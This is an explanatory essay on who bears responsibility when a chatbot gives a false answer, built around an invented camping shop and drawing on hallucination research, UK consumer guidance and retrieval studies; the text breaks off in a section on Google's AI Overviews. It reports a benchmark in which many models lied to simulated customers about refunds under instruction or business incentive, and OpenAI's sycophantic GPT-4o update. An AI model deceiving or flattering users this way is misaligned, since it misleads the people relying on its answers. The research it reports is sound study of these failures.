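# Who is responsible for a chatbot's false answer: the model, the product or the deploying organisation?

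## What stands behind a chatbot's answer, and what does it mean to be responsible for it?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a network that a company has trained on a very large body of text to turn input text into output text. Businesses and public bodies use chatbots to explain prices, refunds and tax rules, and some of the answers are false. A false answer here means an untrue output that a reasonable reader takes as a statement of fact. When someone relies on a false answer and suffers a loss, the blame tends to go to the model, to the product around the model, or to the organisation that put the chatbot before the public. Blaming the model suggests retraining it, blaming the product suggests rewriting its instructions and filters, and blaming the organisation suggests changing how it keeps records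 and supervises suppliers.

### One question, from the customer to the screen

Tarn Outdoor is an invented online shop that sells camping equipment. Customers can return anything within 60 days, including sale items, except clearance stock labelled "final sale". A customer asks the chatbot on the shop's website whether she can return a tent she bought in the sale three weeks earlier. The bot replies that Tarn does not accept returns on sale items. She believes it, keeps the tent, and learns the real policy after the 60 days have run out.

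Several parties contributed to that reply. The developer is the company that trained the model and rents it out. An outside contractor built the chatbot. Tarn is the deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to users under its own name.

The customer controls very little beyond the wording of her question. The next steps are easiest to see in GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, because its builders have published how it works. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a check that rejects any question containing an email address, a phone number or a card number. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS) team that builds the bot, describes a router, a step in which the model classifies the message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance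 can answer, and picks a matching response strategy.

The software also places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see, before the user's message. At Tarn, the contractor wrote these instructions and the shop approved them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, labels each message by its source. OpenAI writes "system" messages, the customer who rents the model writes "developer" messages, and the end user writes "user" messages. If they conflict, the model should give them priority in that order. OpenAI's "developer" is therefore Tarn or its contractor, not the company that trains the model. The developer may be unaware of system messages that OpenAI has inserted, so even Tarn's contractor may not know everything in the input.

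The next part is retrieval, in which the software fetches documents and places them in the model's input so that the model can answer from them. Tarn writes the returns page, but the contractor decides which pages enter the document store, how often the copies are refreshed and how the search ranks them. GOV.UK Chat draws on about 100,000 pages out of more than 700,000, and its search index receives a new copy whenever a page appears or changes, according to DSIT. GDS also weights the search results to favour more current pages. Other teams control much less. DBT, the Department for Business and Trade, gives its chatbot a list of public web addresses and relies on Microsoft Bing's index to find the relevant text, so another company is involved.

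The model turns all of this text into an answer. Tarn cannot alter the model's training, and neither can most deployers. GOV.UK Chat runs on a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic. The government team does not train the model, but it watches for updates that might affect performance. Deployers do choose which model to rent, and DBT launched with GPT-5 after choosing from several providers. They can also give the model instructions. DSIT records that GOV.UK Chat instructs the model to ignore its training data and use only government content. But the model may not comply, and the effects of training remain in the network whatever the prompt contains.

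Before the answer appears, an output filter may check it. GOV.UK Chat uses a second call to a language model for this. *Output guardrails* (2024), a design note from the project, explains that adversarial testing had exposed problems the team did not believe it could solve by rewording the prompt. The team considered several separate checks but settled on a single combined one that cost less, ran faster and let it meet the date of a live pilot. Tarn's contractor chose an even cheaper check, a filter for rude language. A polite sentence about sale items passes through because the filter has no copy of the returns policy to check it against.

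The last step is displaying the answer. Tarn chooses the name and logo in the chat window, what warning to show, if any, and whether to link the answer to its source page. GOV.UK Chat shows new users a warning that it may be inaccurate and links its answers to their sources. A link to Tarn's returns page might have saved the customer her money, but it would also have left part of the checking to her, the only person with no control over the fault.

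The product layer is everything between the model and the user, from the system prompt to the warnings. AI companies themselves distinguish the model from the product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, explains that the company's specification covers the model and not the entire product, and that monitoring, policy enforcement and product features matter too.

Tarn's division of labour is only one arrangement. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) discusses the AI summaries in Google's search results, which a German court treated in June 2026 as an expression of Google's own business. Google supplies the model, the instructions, the search and the screen, and only the underlying web pages belong to others. Blaming the developer and blaming the deployer therefore both mean blaming Google, although retraining the model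 and improving the search remain different jobs. A small shop that rents a finished bot and adds its logo, by contrast, is only a deployer. The government's chatbot falls between the two, since its team built nearly everything except the model.

### Four kinds of false answer

The sentence that misled Tarn's customer could have arisen in any of four ways, and nothing on her screen would have told them apart.

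| Kind | What happened at Tarn | Where the falsehood entered |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | The search found no returns page, and the model supplied a rule that some other shops have | The model |
| Misread | The search found the right page, and the model stretched the "final sale" exception to all sale items | The model, working from a correct document |
| Copied | The search found last year's page, which did exclude sale items, and the model repeated it accurately | The document store |
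| Instructed | The system prompt directed the bot to refuse returns on sale items | The system prompt |

Strictly speaking, only the invented answer is a hallucination, which is a falsehood with no support in the model's instructions or the documents it received. Researchers often use the word more broadly. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucination, where the output contradicts the source document, from extrinsic hallucination, where the output adds something the source cannot confirm. Misreading matches the intrinsic type and invention the extrinsic, except that an extrinsic addition may be true.

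Invented answers also have more than one cause. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises the HALoGEN framework, which sorts errors into faulty recollection of the training data, errors already present in that data, and fabrication where no relevant data existed. An error in the training data resembles a copied answer, because in both cases the model reproduces someone else's mistake. However, Tarn can delete an old page from its store but not an error from the model's training data.

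Quality checks can miss errors that a chatbot copies from its sources. GDS scores its chatbot separately on groundedness (whether the response sticks to the retrieved content) and factual accuracy (whether it matches government pages). An answer that repeats an outdated page is fully grounded but still false. If the official page is wrong, the answer also passes the accuracy check.

An instructed falsehood occurs only if the model follows the instruction. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override, so one of its customers could override it. Models vary widely in how often they comply. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases, including retail refunds. Each of eighteen models first answered a neutral question about what the company owed the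 customer, then dealt with a simulated customer. The researchers scored only the cases in which the company owed something and the model had said so in its first answer, which reduces the chance of mistaking ignorance for lying.

When instructed to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the models lied in about 69% of conversations on average. GPT-5.5 never lied, while Gemma 3 12B lied in at least 95%. When the prompt contained only a business reason to prefer denial, with no mention of lying, the average was about 25%, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro still lied in more than half. The difference between the two averages doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction to lie, because that prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples. The differences between models are more relevant to responsibility. The same instruction produced a false answer from one model and an honest answer from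 another, so both the people who wrote the prompt and the people who trained the model affected the result.

The incentive cases do not fit the table well, because nobody told the model to give the false answer and it had just identified the true policy. The kinds in the table can mix, as they do here and when a search fails and the model invents the missing information. Finding out which layer was at fault requires tests that change one layer at a time.

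### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose Tarn's false answer was invented, and that in May the shop had redesigned its website and moved the returns page. After that, the contractor's search found nothing for questions about returns. The contractor noticed in testing that the bot was making up rules to fill the gap, but told no one. The customer asked about her tent in July. In August Tarn replaced the contractor with a new agency, and the search was still broken when the customer complained in September.

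*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four meanings of "A is responsible for O": causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. At Tarn, who is responsible depends on which meaning is used.

Causal responsibility means having made a difference to whether the false answer occurred. For Porter and colleagues, an actor need only be one cause among others. Under their suggested test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Here the set includes the missing page, a search that nobody had repaired, a model prone to supplying a rule where it had none, and a filter that checked only for rude language. Tarn, the old contractor and the developer all contributed to it. The test also works when there are duplicate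 causes. Suppose the system prompt had independently ordered the bot to refuse returns on sale items. Restoring the page or deleting the order might then have changed nothing if done alone. If we judged each cause only by whether removing it would have prevented the answer, we would count neither, but this test counts both because each belongs to its own sufficient set.

An actor is morally responsible for a result if it is fitting to blame them for it, which requires more than having caused it. According to Porter and colleagues, the actor must also have been able in practice to choose otherwise, have been in a position to foresee the result, and have fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The old contractor meets all these conditions, but the model meets only the causal one, since in their view an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does.

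The developer's responsibility is harder to judge, because it knew that models make things up but knew nothing about Tarn. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that developers are responsible for building systems that are honest about their limitations, institutions for the policies and training around them, and users for how they frame a request, each according to their influence. That would leave the developer with some of the blame and the customer, who asked a plain question, with none. In practice, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame for a wider failure, a pattern Porter and colleagues discuss under the term "moral crumple zone". At Tarn, that operator could easily be a junior assistant whose duties include reading thousands of the bot's conversations.

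Liability is a legal duty to stop, correct or pay for the false answer, and in the UK it falls on the shop. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, makes a business as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another firm designed or provides the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate its customers. Courts elsewhere have also held deployers to their chatbots' answers. So Tarn may have to pay even though it did not train the model, write the prompt or know of the fault. It may have a claim against the old contractor under their contract, but that does not change what it owes the customer.

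Repair responsibility is the duty to prevent the next false answer, whoever was to blame for the last. It is closest to what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. At Tarn, the new agency is now responsible for reconnecting the returns page, although it had nothing to do with the July conversation. The shop also has a duty, because the CMA expects a business to act quickly when its agent goes wrong, for example by refining prompts or workflows. Similarly, in the debate over global justice, David Miller argues, as Thom Brooks summarises him, that a nation may have a responsibility to help another in need even where it lacks causal or moral responsibility.

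Whoever has a duty to repair must also be able to carry it out, which is one of the criteria Porter and colleagues list for assigning a role. The agency can restore the page and add a filter that compares each answer with it, but it cannot retrain the model so that its answers state when no policy was found. The developer can try, and any success would benefit every other shop that rents the model.

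Of the three usual candidates, only the organisation can be responsible in all four senses. A model or a product can cause a false answer, but it cannot deserve blame or owe anyone money. "The model is responsible" is therefore either a diagnosis of the fault or an indirect accusation against the developer, which needs its own argument. The best attribution depends on whether the purpose is to explain the error, judge someone's conduct, compensate the customer or make the next answer true. An attribution that serves one of these purposes may serve another badly, and how far one attribution can serve them all depends on how false answers arise in practice and who can stop them.

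## How does a trained model come to state falsehoods?

When the search at Tarn found no returns page, the model supplied a rule, though it could have replied that it had no policy to go on. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a network to an enormous collection of text so that it predicts each next word, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model with example answers and reward scores until it behaves like an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

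### Writing the truth is harder than recognising it

The first half of the argument compares writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a well-calibrated model has a high failure rate at judging, it must also have a high failure rate at writing.

They begin with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts (V) and errors (E). They assume that the training text contains no errors at all, which is generous to the developer. They then define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The result is a lower bound:

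error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their actual total probability.

The factor of 2 follows from looking at each way the test can go wrong. If a false text passes as valid, the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the test's. If true texts fail, the model gave each of them too little probability to pass. A calibrated model still produces low-probability texts, as a group, about as often as they really occur. The few valid texts in that group can account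 for only a small part of this output, so most of the remainder is false.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. For example, if a model must name the birthday of someone about whom the training text contains nothing, it can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as false, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is slightly higher.

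Pretraining tends to keep δ small. The less probability a model gives to the real text, the more pretraining penalises it. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to everything above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the penalty, so training would move the model in that direction.

A model can avoid errors if it gives up calibration. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a system that gives correct answers to the questions in its database and declines all others. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. In a talk with the same title as their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

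### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from their name. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the minimum error rate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

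The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species, about 20% of future catches should belong to species the naturalist has not yet seen. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many never appeared. A model may well memorise a birthday it saw once. The theorem allows for this, because the errors can come from birthdays missing from the text, which a calibrated base model has to guess.

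The 20% figure is a simplification. For birthdays, the full lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus 2/364, the calibration gap, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and no calibration gap, the error rate is at least about 18% for 100 million examples and at least about 8% for one million.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 samples of film data. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Larger language models that they fine-tuned on biographies showed the same trend. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could also cut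 hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, because it made the models overconfident about facts they had learned well. The experiments were small, and two of the researchers who proposed the theory reviewed the paper, so the results only modestly support claims about the largest models. But they suggest that one cause of false answers is how often each fact appears in the training text, which Tarn cannot control.

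Not every false answer fits this account. Books and articles usually appear many times online, yet models often invent references to them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of their work, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Miscounting letters is also a problem of representation. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes single letters harder to count.

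False statements in the training text are another source of error, which the theorem does not cover. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is whatever the source documents contain, with no separate notion of truth. Under that definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from those documents is not hallucinating, although its user still gets a false answer.

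### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training reduces many of these errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare versions of a model reward guessing. They award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer earns 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even if it were only 1% sure, it would score better on average by guessing.

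Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The model that is 60% sure can now expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from a guess, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

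| Confidence target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A guess with probability p of being right scores an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its scoring guide an honest refusal could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

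Penalising wrong answers can greatly change how models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with −4.8 points per 100 questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

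It is harder to show that these rankings cause developers to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for the scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. They also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and declines if it finds that the two answers disagree. Under plain grading, this reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy in all four models they tried. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised the score at every penalty level, though it took a slightly different form where there was no penalty. The experiment shows that a model with a useful fix would score lower on an accuracy leaderboard, but not that any developer rejected such a fix for that reason.

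The proposal is also limited in practice because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions. Tarn's customer didn't include one, so someone else has to decide how much worse a wrong answer about refunds is than no answer. The shop is better placed to decide that than a company training a model for every purpose.

### How a reward signal changed GPT-4o

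Grading is also part of training itself, through the reward signals developers use to adjust a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During post-training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

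OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the sycophantic update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive results. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

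This is good evidence that training can introduce a fault that no deployer asked for. It is weaker evidence about false answers, because sycophancy covers more than false statements and OpenAI did not count how many the update produced. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also tentative, describing what the company believes happened and what may have contributed. Still, a model that favours agreement can easily state a falsehood when the user is wrong. If Tarn's customer had written "I assume sale items can't be returned?", a sycophantic model might have confirmed it.

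In the same account, OpenAI also admitted that it had until then used its hallucination tests more to track overall progress than to block a launch. It promised to treat hallucination and other behavioural problems as reasons to stop a release. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to change both training techniques and system prompts, so the company itself thought a fault from training could also be addressed outside training.

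### How a model recognises what it does not know

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a search for that mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others as the model produces an answer.

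"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model it examined declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active and pushes the model towards replying that it lacks information. If the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress that default and the model answers. For "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the default remains and the model declines.

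To test whether these features affected the answer, the researchers altered them while the model was running. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently replied that Michael Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the question stayed the same and only the model's internal state changed.

The same failure can occur without interference. According to Anthropic, the model may recognise a name but have no other information about the person, and the recognition alone can switch off the default refusal. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer when the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough.

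These findings may not generalise far. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. The interventions often had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The examples concern people, and the model could handle a question about a shop's returns policy differently. If it handles both in the same way, a chatbot for a famous retailer might be more likely to invent a policy than one for Tarn, because the model would recognise the retailer's name.

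The refusal mechanism appears to come largely from post-training. Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". The developer therefore produced both the model's tendency to guess when it lacks information and a partial defence against it.

### How often current models answer falsely from memory

The most detailed recent figures come from Kalai and colleagues, who put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models in February 2026, using default settings. The table gives the results before and after they added the check for agreement between two answers. The shares of wrong and declined answers come from subtracting their published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

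| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers about equally often, but for different reasons. Gemini answered far more questions correctly than Claude but almost never declined to answer, while Claude declined a third of the questions.

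Newer models do better, at least on a different test. *All evaluations*, a set of rankings from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes AA-Omniscience, which measures what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it cannot. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

The 4% is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. A model that answered 60 questions in 100 correctly, with a 4% hallucination rate, would give one or two wrong answers and decline most of the rest. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate is not a sign of wide knowledge. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and treats refusals as neutral. A score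 of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

Published hallucination rates can change even when the model does not. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Over one afternoon, the model's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. A deployer should therefore be wary of comparing rates from different tests, or of using any of them to predict how often its chatbot will give false answers about its refunds.

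### Is the model to blame?

The best argument for blaming the model is that many deployers can use the same one, and if it tends to guess, all of them start with that problem. The SimpleQA results support this, because the rate of wrong answers to the same questions ranged from 28% to 47% depending on the model, with no shop, retrieval system or brand involved.

A product's instructions can greatly change how often a model states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues added an instruction telling GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would receive credit, so it should make its best guess. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. A contractor who tells a bot to always give the customer an answer might similarly make a model that often declines questions give many wrong answers instead.

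Some facts are also missing or rare in any model's training data. Tarn's 60-day rule may have appeared on a single web page, or the shop may have introduced it after the developer collected the training text. Without the current policy, even an excellent model can avoid a false answer only by declining to answer or guessing correctly. Retrieval is meant to fill such gaps, but it introduces errors of its own.

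The developer is responsible for a model's tendency to guess because it chose the training text, the reward signals and the tests a model must pass before release. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, put much of the emphasis on leaderboards shared across the field. These do create pressure, but a developer can grade its own models differently. It can also foresee the problem, since its own researchers have published papers about it. Remedies exist too. The agreement check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, though it also lowered accuracy by seven points and required extra computation.

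Whether a developer deserves blame for leaving out such a remedy depends partly on what people use the model for. Losing seven points of accuracy may be too much for a quiz app but well worth it for a chatbot that explains refunds, and the deployer usually knows which of these it is building. Buyers also contribute to the incentives. If Tarn's contractor chose its model for its high accuracy ranking, it may have rewarded the guessing that misled the customer.

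## How can the system prompt and product design produce a false answer?

Tarn and its contractor chose the model's instructions, its documents and the window where customers read its answers, though they had no part in training it. Each of these choices can make a false answer more likely, and researchers have measured several of the effects. Some tested the same models with different prompts or documents, while others checked the answers of products already in public use.

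### Instructions to be brief or to commit to an answer

A shop might tell its bot to give short replies because they fit on a phone screen and cost less to generate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that instruction on 17 models. The researchers, from the AI testing company Giskard, collected satirical articles and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish, and produced questions that treated the content as true. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. A false answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister.

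The models received the questions with either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for a brief answer. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also served as judges and rated each reply by majority vote. In 11 of the 17 models, asking for a brief answer significantly reduced resistance to the false content, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short reply leaves too little room to explain what is wrong with a question, but they did not test this separately.

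The same problem could arise with Tarn's policy. A bot limited to five words might tell every customer "Yes, within 60 days", which is false for anyone who bought clearance stock.

Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how firmly the user stated a false claim, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". A confident tone made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claim, by up to 15%. The three Claude models and three Llama models in the test showed no significant effect. A product can influence the user's tone. If Tarn's chat window offers ready-made questions to click on, the contractor chooses how firmly the customer's question is worded.

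These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Newer models may cope better with a word limit. Pressure to commit to an answer can also lead to false answers. An instruction to make a best guess more than tripled GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers.

### Incomplete and outdated documents

The text a search retrieves can be about the right subject and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. One of the paper's test questions asks how many food allergens US law requires on labels. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two Google researchers who co-wrote the paper, explain in their summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, that the answer has been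 nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. An article on how allergies develop would be relevant but insufficient. The definition does not require the text to be true, so a 2022 article that lists eight allergens would be sufficient, as would last year's returns page at Tarn.

To see how models perform, Joren and colleagues had people label whether each of 115 difficult questions came with enough text to answer it. About 55% did.

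| Model | Wrong with sufficient text | Wrong with insufficient text | Declined with insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

The groups are small, so a single question moves a figure by nearly two percentage points, but the effect of a bad search still clearly depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made very few mistakes when the documents it was given contained the answer and many when they did not, while GPT-4o's error rate hardly changed. A contractor who tested both models only with complete documents would prefer Claude, and might regret that choice when a page was missing.

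Giving a model insufficient documents may even be worse than giving it none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because the second figure covers only the questions for which the documents were insufficient, and these may be harder than the full set used for the first figure.

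Models declined to answer less often when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of the drop is welcome, since the documents often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any added text makes a model more confident, whether or not it helps. Their prompt may also have contributed. They instructed the models to answer accurately and concisely and to end with "The answer is:" followed by an answer, without mentioning the option of saying "I don't know".

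In July, Tarn's search found nothing. If it had found a page about returning faulty goods, which doesn't cover sale items, the bot might have been even more likely to make up a rule.

A product could refuse to answer whenever a checking model classifies the documents as insufficient. That would discard many good answers, because the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of such questions in standard test sets, through prior knowledge, inference or luck. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence and declined only when the two together predicted an error. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples that included "I don't know", but its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75% on one test set. An experiment with one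 small model and 2,000 training examples is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve, but in this study the fix outside the model worked better.

### Two people or firms with the same name

A search can also return accurate information about the wrong person. Joren and colleagues mention cases in which the official answer to a test question concerned one person and the retrieved text described another with the same name. They also discuss a document that places someone called Ali in Paris. This doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The document would settle it if it added that Ali had taken a train from Paris to Marseille.

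Suppose a Canadian shop is also called Tarn Outdoor and refuses all returns on sale items. A bot that searches the open web might retrieve both shops' policies and give the British customer the Canadian rule. The answer would match a real page, so a check that compares it only with the retrieved text would not catch the error. Joren and colleagues give no rate for such mix-ups, and the studies of finished products below do not count them separately, so it is hard to tell how common they are. The contractor can make them less likely by restricting the search to the shop's own pages, much as DBT gives its chatbot a list of permitted addresses.

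### How often finished products get the news wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as the public uses them. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries asked the assistants questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists from these organisations evaluated more than 3,000 responses in June and July 2025, according to a companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC.

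The EBU and BBC report that 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% and includes attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Serious accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, according to the Journalism.co.uk article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The 45% is therefore not a rate of false answers, though headlines can easily give that impression.

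Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, while every other assistant had them in less than 25%. The study cannot show whether Google's model, its search or the way the product attached links caused the problems, because the journalists saw only the final answers. The journalists also had an interest in the result, since they were judging how other companies' products used their employers' work, but they were well qualified to spot a misquoted story.

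The assistants seem to have been improving. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, compares the study with an earlier one by the BBC and reports that significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only questions about the BBC's own news, since the study's overall figure was 45%. All four companies have replaced their models since then, so these figures are not a good guide to their products in late 2026.

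### Citations that do not support the answer

Google's AI Overviews, the search summaries at issue in the German ruling, include links meant to support their content. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked whether the links do so. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they used software to search Google for 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them (13.7%).

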